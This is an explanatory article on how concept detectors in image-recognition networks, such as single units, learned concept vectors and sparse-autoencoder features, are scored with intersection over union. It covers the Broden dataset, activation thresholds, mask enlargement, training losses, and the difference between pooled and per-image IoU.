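# Evaluating Concept Detectors in Vision Networks with Intersection over Union and Visual Inspection

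## Concept detectors and the labelled images that test them

A concept detector uses the internal activations of an image-recognition network to mark where in an image some concept, such as "dog" or "wheel", appears. Researchers build these detectors to find out what a network has learned, and they test them on images in which people have outlined the concept. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the detector's region and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Much of this practice goes back to two papers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used IoU to score single components of a network, and *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) extended the scoring to weighted combinations of components. Both used the Broden collection of labelled images.

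### Units and activation maps

The networks in both papers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at every position, and adds up the products. Most networks then replace any negative sum with zero. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map, which has high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps from the layer before. Early filters can therefore detect little more than edges and colours, while later ones can respond to arrangements of them. A filter and its map together form a unit, which many papers also call a channel or a neuron.

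Activation maps are usually much coarser than the image. The software that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released feeds images of 227 by 227 pixels to AlexNet, an early network that both papers examine closely. *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, by Fong and Vedaldi, reports that each map at conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer, has only 13 by 13 positions. Each activation value therefore stands for a square about 17 pixels on a side, although it depends on a wider area of the image. The layer has 256 units, so it produces 256 of these maps for each image.

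Training adjusts a network's weights to make its final answer correct, without anyone specifying what the units in between should respond to. Those units end up responding to whatever helps, yet some seem very specific. Bau and colleagues describe one that picks out table lamps in a network trained to name places, and another that picks out bicycle wheels in a network trained to name objects. According to the project page at MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Network Dissection, many units respond to particular objects although the training labels named only whole scenes. If such units are common, a person could follow part of what the network computes by examining its units one at a time.

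Earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues gave reason to doubt that single units are special, because it found them no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. On that view, the images that most strongly activate almost any mixture will share some theme, just as those for a "lamp unit" do.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a single unit of the trained network, left unchanged. The researcher fits no new parameters and only searches a list of concepts for the one whose labelled regions best match the unit's activation map.

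In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues asked whether interpretable units reflect a special alignment between units and human concepts, and which kinds of network and training produce more of them. They treated every unit as a candidate detector for every concept in Broden, and scored each layer by the number of different concepts that at least one unit matched. To test whether random mixtures of units would match as many concepts, they took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained to classify places and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256 and loses no information. The number of matched concepts fell by 80%. For a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated units. Accuracy reached 51.7%, against 51.9% when they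 retrained without the rotation. The rotated network was about as good at its task but far harder to interpret, so single units do align with human concepts better than random mixtures do. The experiment did not compare single units with mixtures chosen to match a particular concept.

Such a mixture is called a concept vector, a list of weights with one for each unit in the layer. A researcher fits the weights on labelled images so that the weighted sum of the units is high where the concept appears. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Because the fitting uses labels, researchers need to test the vector on different images, so Fong and Vedaldi split Broden into a training and a validation part.

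Net2Vec examined whether one unit is enough to capture a concept and whether a unit serves only one concept. Fong and Vedaldi argue that at least some concepts must be spread over several units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network might need to make sense of a complicated scene. They fitted a vector for each concept and found that, on average, it did better than the best single unit in every layer of AlexNet. They also compared the vectors with one another, which showed relations between concepts that a catalogue of single units could not have shown. At conv5, the nearest neighbour of "dog" was "cat", with "horse" next, and when they added "blue" to the vector for "grass" and subtracted "green", the closest concept was "sky".

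Both approaches start from a list of human concepts. A third kind of detector, the discovered feature, does without one at the outset: an algorithm looks for recurring directions in a layer's activations, and people try to name them afterwards. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers first developed for language models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe it as a small network with two halves. Write x for the list of activations that the large network produces for an image. The encoder computes a longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

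z = σ(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are grids of learned weights, b is a learned offset, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many entries of z. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries. Each entry of z is one feature. Since only a few features are active for any image, researchers hope each will stand for something a person can recognise.

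However, nothing in that objective refers to human concepts such as dogs or wheels. Klotz and colleagues list the known ways in which features fail to match human concepts. One concept can split across several features, as when one responds to stripes and another to the belly region, and neither alone tracks "striped belly". A general feature can fail to respond to some examples of its concept, which narrower features detect instead. Concepts that often occur together can merge into one feature. Still, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered recognisable concepts from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. The autoencoders were trained only on activations from ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, but they recovered concepts labelled in a separate dataset, ADE20K, better than older decomposition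 methods did on almost every measure of agreement.

All three kinds of detector can be tested in much the same way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats single neurons, linear combinations and autoencoder features alike, as functions that take an input and return a number. Testing any of them requires comparing that number with labels.

### The Broden dataset

The labels in both founding papers come from Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Broden is a probe dataset, meaning that it is used to test a trained network, which need not have been trained on it. Bau and colleagues assembled it because no single dataset covered both simple properties, such as colour, and complex ones, such as objects. They merged five datasets: ADE (scenes, objects and their parts), Pascal-Context (objects), Pascal-Part (parts of objects), OpenSurfaces (materials)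 and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program also labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. Broden has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories. The examples in the table are from *Network Dissection* (2017).

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source | Extent of label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE | Whole image | street |
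| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context | Pixels | flower |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part | Pixels | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | Pixels | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures | Whole image | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated by program | Pixels | pink |

The category counts add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the stated total. The most likely reason is that some words count in more than one category, for instance as both an object and a part.

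To reconcile the vocabularies of the five collections merged into Broden, Bau and colleagues joined labels that share a synonym, ignored words of position such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms as too general (such as "machine" for "car"). They kept a concept only if at least ten images showed it. A pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, so detectors for cats, legs and black things can all correctly respond to it.

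The averages in the table vary widely. A colour appears in nearly every image, while a typical scene has 38 images, so the score for a rare concept is based on few examples. Fong and Vedaldi had to drop eight scene concepts because the validation set had no examples of them, which left 1,189 concepts.

Scenes and textures also differ from the other categories in having no outline. The label "bedroom", for example, covers the whole photograph. Network Dissection still scored units against these concepts, which is an odd standard because a unit that responds to beds can cover only a fraction of a "bedroom" label, however reliably it fires in bedrooms. Fong and Vedaldi left both categories out of their tests of where a concept appears, but kept them in a separate test of whether a concept appears anywhere in the image. Removing the 468 scenes and 47 textures from the 1,197 concepts leaves the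 682 for which Net2Vec reports segmentation results.

### When the labels are at fault

A low score has two possible explanations. The detector may be poor, or the labels may lack what it detects.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept absent from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of such a concept that a unit might well detect. Broden also lacks some ordinary nouns. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) examined the final layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, where each unit's correct name is the place it stands for. Only 267 of those names appear in Broden, so no search of its labels could return the exact answer for the other 98 units. Missing labels do not explain all the errors, since Network Dissection picked the correct name for only 43.82% of the 267 units whose names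 were available.

Gaps seem to be worst for the simple patterns that early layers detect. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge whether a label described the image patches that activated a unit most strongly. For units that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels at conv5 but only 37% at the first layer. Acceptance of descriptions written by people fell much less, from 91% to 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure to Broden's colours and textures, which describe only a minority of first-layer units well. The small drop for human descriptions supports this, because it suggests that people free to choose their own words could describe most of those units.

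A dataset's labels can also be too broad or too narrow for the concept a unit detects. A unit that responds only to the wooden legs of stools, another example from Zhou and colleagues, will overlap a little with "chair" but miss most of every chair, so its score will be low even though it responds consistently to one thing. Unit 66 of AlexNet's conv5 appears to respond to a broader concept than its labels describe, the torsos of farm animals. Fong and Vedaldi report its scores as 0.2126 for "sheep", 0.2088 for "horse" and 0.1968 for "cow". Network Dissection keeps only the best label, so it would classify the unit as a sheep detector even though the score for "horse" is only 0.004 lower.

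Annotators also leave some objects unlabelled even when the vocabulary includes them. If a photograph shows two dogs and the annotator outlined only one, every pixel that a detector correctly marks on the second dog counts as an error. Merged datasets are prone to this problem because the makers of each source labelled what they cared about. A photograph from a collection of materials, for example, may show a chair labelled only "wood". Bau and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring a concept only on images that have at least one label from the same category. This keeps images with no object labels from counting against a chair detector, but an image with a labelled table and an unlabelled chair can still lower its score. Fong and Vedaldi attribute their low scores for "bottle" and "chair" to the images for these concepts coming from more than one source dataset, but they did not test that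 explanation separately.

Labels can also be wrong. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, used a later repackaging of Broden that consists of cropped images sorted by concept. When some of their results looked inconsistent, they inspected the worst-performing concepts by eye and found annotation errors. They discarded 27 of the 170 concepts, including "clock", "eye", "mouth" and "faucet". Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time, even in a dataset that people use as ground truth. These ones may have entered with the cropping, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the original pixel labels are wrong.

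## Turning activations into a predicted mask

IoU compares two sets of pixels, but a unit produces a coarse grid of numbers. To turn this grid into a mask, researchers apply a threshold, which sets how high an activation must be to count as a detection, and enlarge the grid to the size of the labelled image. A learned detector also needs weights for combining units. Researchers can do each of these steps in different ways, and their choices can change a detector's score even when the network stays the same.

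### The activation threshold

Units differ in scale, so an activation of 10 may be ordinary for one unit and rare for another. Bau and colleagues therefore give each unit k its own threshold T_k, defined by

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Here a_k is the unit's activation at one position in one image, and the probability is taken over all positions in all images of the probe dataset. T_k is the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of these positions. Conv5 of AlexNet has 169 positions per image, so 60,000 images give about ten million activations, of which about 50,000 exceed T_k. That averages less than one position per image. Since a unit often exceeds T_k at several neighbouring positions in the same image, many images have no positions above the threshold.

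The threshold calculation uses no labels, so a unit has the same threshold for "dog" as for "wheel". The threshold also fixes roughly how much area the unit can mark, which limits its IoU for a large concept.

Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold to bring out the specific concepts that single units respond to. They tested thresholds that let between 0.25% and 4% of positions pass, using the conv5 units of an AlexNet trained to classify places. Fewer objects appeared among the units' labels when the threshold was tighter than 0.5%, and more units received general labels such as colours and textures when it was looser. For example, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but when enough weak activations pass, the best label for both is the colour brown.

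*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same pattern for 100 randomly chosen units, with ranges from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Wide ranges favoured colours and narrow ones favoured objects. The paper attributes this to units recognising different concepts at different levels of activation. A simpler explanation is that a lower threshold makes a larger mask, which suits large concepts. The paper rejects this because a larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts. That argument seems incomplete, because IoU also depends on the union. Once a mask has covered a small object, every further pixel lowers the score, whereas the score for a colour that fills half the image can keep rising. Both effects may well contribute to the pattern.

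A label such as "horse" describes only a unit's strongest activations. The next layer of the network also receives the weaker ones, and the label may be wrong for those.

### Enlarging the map

The activation map is usually enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel an average of the four nearest grid values, weighted towards the closer ones. Bau and colleagues place each grid value at the centre of its receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the enlarged map can be a few pixels out of place if a unit responds mainly to something off-centre in that area.

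Network Dissection enlarges the activation map and then applies the threshold. Net2Vec applies the threshold first, turning every activation into 1 or 0, and then enlarges the resulting grid. Interpolation produces fractions between 0 and 1, so a second threshold, at 0.5, is needed to produce a binary mask.

A two-by-two map with one activation of 10 and three of 0 illustrates the difference. The threshold is 2, and the map is enlarged to five by five pixels, with the original values kept at the corners.

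```
Activations after enlargement

10.0   7.5   5.0   2.5   0.0
 7.5   5.6   3.8   1.9   0.0
 5.0   3.8   2.5   1.3   0.0
 2.5   1.9   1.3   0.6   0.0
 0.0   0.0   0.0   0.0   0.0

Enlarge, then threshold      Threshold, then enlarge

# # # # .                    # # . . .
# # # . .                    # # . . .
# # # . .                    . . . . .
# . . . .                    . . . . .
. . . . .                    . . . . .
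```

With an activation of 10, enlarging first marks 11 pixels and thresholding first marks 4. With an activation of 3, enlarging first marks only 3 pixels, while thresholding first still marks 4. Network Dissection enlarges first, so its masks grow with the strength of the activation. Net2Vec thresholds first, so an activation just above the threshold produces the same mask as a very high one. Neither order uses the object's true outline, so neither is more accurate in general.

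Fong and Vedaldi reversed the earlier order, thresholding the maps before enlarging them, so that single units would be treated the same way as combinations of units, which add up thresholded maps. They also stopped centring the values on receptive fields, to reduce computing time. For several of their pictures, including the one of the "farm animal torso" unit, they enlarged the maps first because the outlines look smoother. The masks in those pictures therefore differ slightly from the ones used to compute the scores.

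Coarser maps also seem to lower scores. Fong and Vedaldi found that the last layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, scored worse than the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The GoogLeNet layer's maps have only 7 by 7 positions, while the VGG16 layer's have 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 by 14 positions scored better than the VGG16 layer. The two GoogLeNet layers also differ in depth, but deeper layers usually do better in these tests, so depth is unlikely to explain why the earlier layer scored higher.

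Scores from two papers may differ only because the papers make masks differently. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) avoids this by applying the same mask rules to its own detectors and to the Network Dissection and Net2Vec detectors it compares them with.

### Learning a weighted combination

For a concept vector, Net2Vec starts from the thresholded maps of all the units in a layer. At each position it adds up the weights of the units that are above their thresholds, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

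M(x) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A_k(x) is the activation map of unit k for image x, w_k is the unit's weight, and σ is the sigmoid function. 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The predicted mask covers the locations where M is above 0.5.

Suppose three units have weights of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.9 for "dog". Where only the first and third are active, the sum is 0.3 and the sigmoid gives 0.57, so the position counts as dog. Where only the second and third are active, the sum is −0.4 and the sigmoid gives 0.40, so it does not. Because σ(0) is 0.5, a position passes whenever the weights of its active units sum to more than zero. A unit with a positive weight is therefore enough on its own, so no choice of weights can make the detector require two units to be active together.

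The detector applies the same weights at every position and uses only the activations at that position. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, describes this as a 1×1 convolution, a filter that covers one position of the map at a time. The detector can therefore use information about a position's surroundings only if the activations at that position already contain it.

To find the weights, Fong and Vedaldi compare M with the reference mask L, which is 1 at pixels labelled with the concept and 0 elsewhere. They minimise a weighted cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. For one pixel it is

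−[ α · L · log M + (1 − α) · (1 − L) · log(1 − M) ]

where α is one minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. (The formula in the paper omits the logarithms, although the text calls the loss a cross-entropy.) The weighting is there because most concepts are small. If a concept fills 5% of the average image, a detector that marks nothing is right about 95% of the pixels. With α at 0.95, a missed pixel costs 19 times as much as a falsely marked one, and marking nothing is no longer an easy way to a low loss.

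Fong and Vedaldi trained each vector by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of images. They used batches of 64, a learning rate (the size of the adjustments) of 0.0001, and 30 passes through the data. They also used momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. They trained each concept's vector only on images that contain the concept. A "dog" vector therefore learns to separate dogs from their surroundings, but training never penalises it for marking a cat in a picture without dogs.

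### Choosing on one set of images, scoring on another

The split of Broden into training and validation images matters for single units as well as for concept vectors. The choice of a unit from all those in the layer depends on the images, even though the unit is not fitted to the concept.

Suppose that all 256 units at conv5 have a true IoU of 0.03 for some concept, and that with few test images each measured score has a random error of typically 0.01. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 256 measured scores will be about 0.058, nearly double the true value. A researcher who picks the best unit and reports its score on the same images will therefore tend to overstate how well it detects the concept. The inflation grows with the number of units, and it is worst for rare concepts, whose scores are the noisiest.

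The best of many noisy IoU scores tends to be too high, so Fong and Vedaldi pick the best unit for each concept on the training images and report its IoU on the validation images. Bau and colleagues pick the best of 1,197 concepts for each unit without such a split, so their best scores are inflated too. The effect is probably small for concepts with hundreds of images, but it could decide which label a unit gets when a concept has close to ten images, the minimum in Broden.

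The lists in Fong and Vedaldi's supplement show that a unit chosen on the training images can do badly on the validation images. Unit 19 of AlexNet's first layer was the best on the training images for 25 different concepts. On the validation images it scored 0.2461 for "aquarium" and 0.2061 for "swimming pool", which suggests that it responds to blue. It scored 0.0000 for "wave" and "base", two more of those 25 concepts. For some of the 25, its score may have been low even on the training images, since no first-layer unit is likely to detect something as complex as a wave well.

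### Combinations against single units

Using this split, Fong and Vedaldi compared the learned vector with the best single unit for each concept, both at predicting masks and at detecting whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The percentages are the share of concepts for which the learned vector did at least as well as the single unit.

| AlexNet layer | Units | Masks (682 concepts) | Presence in image (1,189 concepts) |
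|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 192 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 384 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 256 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Ties count in favour of the combination, so the share of real improvements may be lower. Where the combination did improve on the best unit, it raised IoU by up to 0.4, and for colours it reached up to four times the single-unit score. In versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example by tracking objects in video, combinations scored five to six times as high as single units, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the networks trained without labels spread each concept over more units.

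Combinations of units may score higher partly because they can mark more of an image, which has little to do with how a network stores concepts. A single unit can mark only about 0.5% of positions, whereas a combination of units that fire in different places can mark much more. For a colour that fills a third of an image, the extra area would raise the overlap even if no unit in the combination were better than the best single unit. The number of units each category needs is consistent with this explanation. When Fong and Vedaldi retrained the conv5 vectors using only the units with the largest weights, the scores peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. (*Local Concept Embeddings* later compared its method with a 16-unit version of Net2Vec.) But objects also did better with several units, even though they are often small enough for area to matter less.

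To some extent, the same units also matter in both kinds of detector. For 82% of concepts at conv5, units that scored well alone tended to receive larger positive weights, and the correlation was statistically significant. At conv1, this was true for only 47%.

At conv5, the combination did worse than the single unit for about a quarter of the concepts (roughly 166 of 682). This needs explaining, because a single unit is one of the possible combinations. If training worked perfectly and its results generalized to new images, the combination should hardly ever do worse.

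Fong and Vedaldi found that the losing concepts were mostly of two sorts. Some had very few training images, usually between 10 and 100. With so few images to fit 256 weights, the vector learns details that do not recur in other images. This also explains why adding units can lower the score. In their supplement, scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as units were added, but those for "bird" and "cow" peaked early and then fell slightly, and the score for "tv monitor" dropped sharply.

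The other losing concepts were very small objects, averaging around 1% of the image or less. On a map of 13 by 13 positions, 1% is fewer than two positions. The weighted loss counts each missed pixel of such an object 99 times as much as a pixel wrongly included in the mask, so training depends on one or two heavily weighted positions per image. Fong and Vedaldi describe this training as unstable. The table gives some support to this explanation. Deeper layers have coarser maps, and the combination's record gets steadily worse with depth for masks but stays level for presence in the image, where position does not matter. But the two columns cover different sets of concepts, and Fong and Vedaldi did not retrain the losing vectors with another loss to see whether they would improve.

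### Changing the training for body parts

Schwalbe tried other losses because Net2Vec did poorly on parts of objects, with an average IoU below 0.05. These parts matter in practice because someone checking a pedestrian detector for automated driving may want to know whether it represents arms and legs. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) reproduced the Net2Vec result and pointed out that a mask covering the whole image can score as high. The paper changes nearly every training setting.

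| Setting | Fong and Vedaldi | Schwalbe |
|---|---|---|
| Input from each unit | 1 or 0, after the activation threshold | The activation itself |
| Bias | None | One learned number per concept |
| Loss | Cross-entropy weighted by concept size | Dice |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Images per batch | 64 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | At most 5 |

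The bias is a constant added to the weighted sum. When it is negative, the evidence from the units has to exceed a certain amount before the detector includes a position in the mask, so the detector can require evidence from several units. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each weight.

Schwalbe dropped the activation threshold because calculating it meant holding the whole dataset's activations in memory, which is not feasible for large networks. Dropping it made no noticeable difference to the scores. Zhou and colleagues found that the threshold had a strong effect, which may be explained by their use of single units as detectors. For a single unit, the threshold alone determines what the mask contains, whereas a learned detector has weights and a final cut that can also determine this. Schwalbe's evidence is limited, though, because the threshold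 was tested before the other changes, when the scores for body parts may still have been too close to those of an all-positive mask to show much difference.

The Dice loss for an image is

1 − 2 Σ(M · L) / (Σ M + Σ L)

with M for the detector's output and L for the reference mask, as before, and sums over all pixels. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two do not overlap at all. Suppose a hand fills 1% of an image, and the detector marks the hand plus an area around it ten times as large. The IoU is 1/11, or 0.09. Under Net2Vec's weighting, all those false pixels together cost only about a tenth as much as missing the hand would, so the training has little reason to tighten the mask. The Dice loss is 0.83, which is still close to its maximum. It therefore penalises the kind of oversized mask that gives small parts a low IoU, and it does so without any weighting by size.

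It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the loss, because Schwalbe chose the optimiser first, then the batch size and learning rate, and compared losses only at the end. Cross-entropy with weights recalculated for each batch was also a workable replacement for Net2Vec's version. The faster and more adaptive training may therefore have mattered as much as Dice.

The new settings considerably improved the scores for parts on Broden in both AlexNet and VGG16. Schwalbe then trained detectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and later used them to test whether a person's size in the picture matters. The networks now included Mask R-CNN, a much larger model that finds and outlines objects. The detectors generally worked well, and clearly best in Mask R-CNN, but those for hands and feet remained weak in the two smaller networks.

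Schwalbe suggests that the coarse maps and rough reference masks are the cause. MS COCO marks joint positions rather than limb outlines, so Schwalbe drew arms and legs as lines between joints, and hands, feet and eyes as dots. A detector that outlined a hand perfectly would lose points because its mask would not match the dot. Coarse maps cannot be the whole explanation, because the later layers, which have the coarsest maps, gave the best results overall.

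The improvement on Broden came from fitting the detectors differently, since the trained AlexNet and VGG16 networks were the same. This means the activations already contained information about arms and legs that Net2Vec's detector training had failed to extract, which changes how to interpret its low scores for parts.

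## Calculating IoU over one image and over many

Given a predicted mask and a reference mask, every pixel of an image belongs to one of four groups. True positives (TP) are in both masks, false positives (FP) only in the predicted mask, false negatives (FN) only in the reference mask, and true negatives in neither. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, define IoU from the first three:

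IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The denominator of IoU is the union of the two masks. It excludes true negatives, so background pixels that a detector correctly leaves unmarked do not count toward its score.

The formula determines the IoU for a single image. A probe dataset has thousands of images, and researchers combine results across them in several ways, which can give very different scores for the same masks.

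### IoU and the F1 score

Many papers report the Dice score instead of IoU. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for biomedical image analysis, points out that Dice is the same as the F1 score applied to pixels:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Write U for the union, TP + FP + FN. The denominator of F1 is then U + TP. Dividing top and bottom by U gives

F1 = 2·(TP/U) / (1 + TP/U) = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

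An IoU of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, and an IoU of 0.2 to an F1 of 0.33. F1 is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Because F1 always rises with IoU, both scores rank any two predicted masks for the same image in the same order. *Metrics reloaded* leaves the choice between them to the preference of the user or the research community.

IoU and F1 can rank detectors differently when the scores are averaged over images. Suppose one detector has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images, while another has 1.0 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The second detector has the higher mean IoU, at 0.525 against 0.5. But its mean F1 is only 0.55, against 0.67 for the first, because converting IoU to F1 raises middling scores more than extreme ones. A reader can convert a single score from one measure to the other, but needs the separate image scores to convert a mean.

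### Pooling the pixels or averaging the images

Let M_i be the predicted mask for image i, L_i the reference mask, and N the number of images. Pooled IoU adds up the intersections and the unions over all images and divides once:

pooled IoU = Σ_i |M_i ∩ L_i| / Σ_i |M_i ∪ L_i|

Per-image IoU divides separately for each image, and a paper can then report the mean:

IoU_i = |M_i ∩ L_i| / |M_i ∪ L_i|

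mean per-image IoU = (1/N) · Σ_i IoU_i

The names for these scores vary. Fong and Vedaldi call the pooled score set IoU, and Wang and colleagues call it per-dataset IoU. In reasoning segmentation, where a model outlines whatever a written request refers to, the pooled score is usually called cumulative IoU (cIoU) and the per-image mean is usually called generalized IoU (gIoU), according to the survey *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (2025).

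Take three images of 100 pixels each, all of which contain the concept.

| Image | Reference pixels | Predicted pixels | Shared pixels | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 28 | 42 | 0.67 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.00 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Sum | 55 | 38 | 32 | 61 | |

Pooled IoU is 32/61, or 0.52. The per-image mean is 0.32. The gap arises because pooled IoU is itself a weighted average of the per-image scores, in which each image's weight is the size of its union:

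pooled IoU = Σ_i U_i · IoU_i / Σ_i U_i

Image A contains 42 of the 61 union pixels, so it has 69% of the weight in pooled IoU, while B has 8%. If the detector had marked B perfectly, pooled IoU would have risen only from 0.52 to 0.61, but the per-image mean would have risen from 0.32 to 0.65.

The weighting can also change which detector scores best. A second detector might mark 12 pixels of the object in A, 4 in B and 8 in C, with no false positives. Its per-image scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.80, so its mean is 0.63, about twice that of the first detector. Its pooled IoU is 24/55, or 0.44, which is lower than the first detector's 0.52. A researcher who picks the best unit by pooled IoU, as Fong and Vedaldi do, would choose the first detector even though it misses B entirely.

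*DSRS* (2026), a paper on segmenting driving scenes that reports both scores, notes that pooling has the advantage of keeping samples with small regions from affecting the result disproportionately. Scores for small regions are unstable. If the object in B is a row of five pixels and a detector marks a row of the same length two pixels to the side, the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. The same sideways shift of a block four pixels high and ten wide gives an IoU of 0.67. Concept detectors work from coarse activation maps and often from imprecise labels, so such errors are common, and a per-image mean for a small concept partly measures the resolution of the map.

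Pooled IoU favours large objects because small ones have little weight when both are in the same pool. Schwalbe remarks that it also penalises errors on small objects more, since the same error lowers the IoU of a small object further. A test set with only small objects has no large objects to raise the total. Schwalbe had to allow for this when testing body-part detectors separately on people of different apparent sizes. The scores differed between the size groups, but by no more than expected from the measure's harsher treatment of small objects, so Schwalbe found no evidence that the networks represented one size better than another.

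### Several objects in one image

Scoring images separately does not remove the bias toward large objects within an image. If a photograph shows one dog close to the camera and another far away, the near dog makes up most of the union. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) shows this by placing large and small objects in an image and gradually extending the predicted mask over one object at a time. The usual pooled score rose steeply as the mask filled a large object but barely changed as it filled small ones.

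Scoring each object separately would solve this, but nothing in a predicted mask links a false positive to a particular object. Wang and colleagues divide the false positives in an image among its objects in proportion to each object's size. On the four datasets with separate outlines for each object, this usually gave nearly the same result as the per-image score. For one model on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the averages over classes were 69.8% per object and 70.2% per image. They conclude that per-image scores are a good substitute where a dataset does not outline objects individually.

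Researchers can score a model more strictly if it returns a separate box for each object. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, pair predicted boxes with true ones when they train a model to find parts of objects. They add up the IoU of the pairs and divide by the number of predicted or true boxes, whichever is larger. With two true boxes, three predictions and pairs that score 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 1.4/3, or about 0.47. An extra box lowers the score by the same amount whatever its size. Concept detectors produce one mask for the whole image, so researchers would have to split that mask into objects before using this method.

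### Images on which the detector marks nothing

Images like B are common in practice. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single unit for a concept had an IoU of 0 on many images that contain the concept, often because no activation passed the activation threshold. Their formula for pooled IoU counts such images, since the reference pixels of a missed object stay in the union, although they write that it does not consider them. But leaving B out would raise pooled IoU only from 0.52 to 0.57, and nobody could tell from a score of 0.52 that the detector had completely missed one object in three.

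Fong and Vedaldi exclude zeros from the means they print beside their curves of per-image scores for "dog" and "train". For images A to C, excluding zeros raises the mean from 0.32 to 0.48. The mean without zeros is a reasonable measure of how well the detector outlines the objects it finds, but it can rise when the detector gets worse. If the detector also missed the object in C, it would rise to 0.67, while the full mean would fall to 0.22 and pooled IoU to 0.49.

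### Which images enter the calculation

Unlike the earlier images, image D does not contain the concept, but the detector still marks 20 pixels in it. Adding D leaves the pooled intersection at 32 pixels and raises the union from 61 to 81, so pooled IoU falls from 0.52 to 0.40. With ten such images instead of one, it would fall to 0.12. Whether these false alarms count depends on which images the researchers include, and three influential papers include different ones.

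In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues guard against gaps in the labels by summing only over images with a label from the concept's category. For the concept "dog", image D counts if it has a labelled sofa, because both are objects, but not if it has no object labels. This means that the sum includes more images for some categories than for others. Nearly every image in Broden has colour labels, so a false alarm for "red" lowers the IoU almost anywhere, while a false alarm for "wheel" has no effect in an image without labelled parts.

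Fong and Vedaldi train and score each detector only on images that contain its concept. Marking the grass around a dog therefore lowers a "dog" detector's score, but false alarms in pictures without dogs do not. Their separate test of whether a concept appears in an image uses equal numbers of images with and without the concept. But they train a second set of weights for that test, which combines each unit's average activation over the whole image, so the test does not check the vector that produces the masks.

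A third approach includes every image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced human labels with the output of a segmentation model that can mark 1,825 concepts in any photograph. They write IoU as a ratio of probabilities over all positions in all the images:

IoU = P(concept present and unit above threshold) / P(concept present or unit above threshold)

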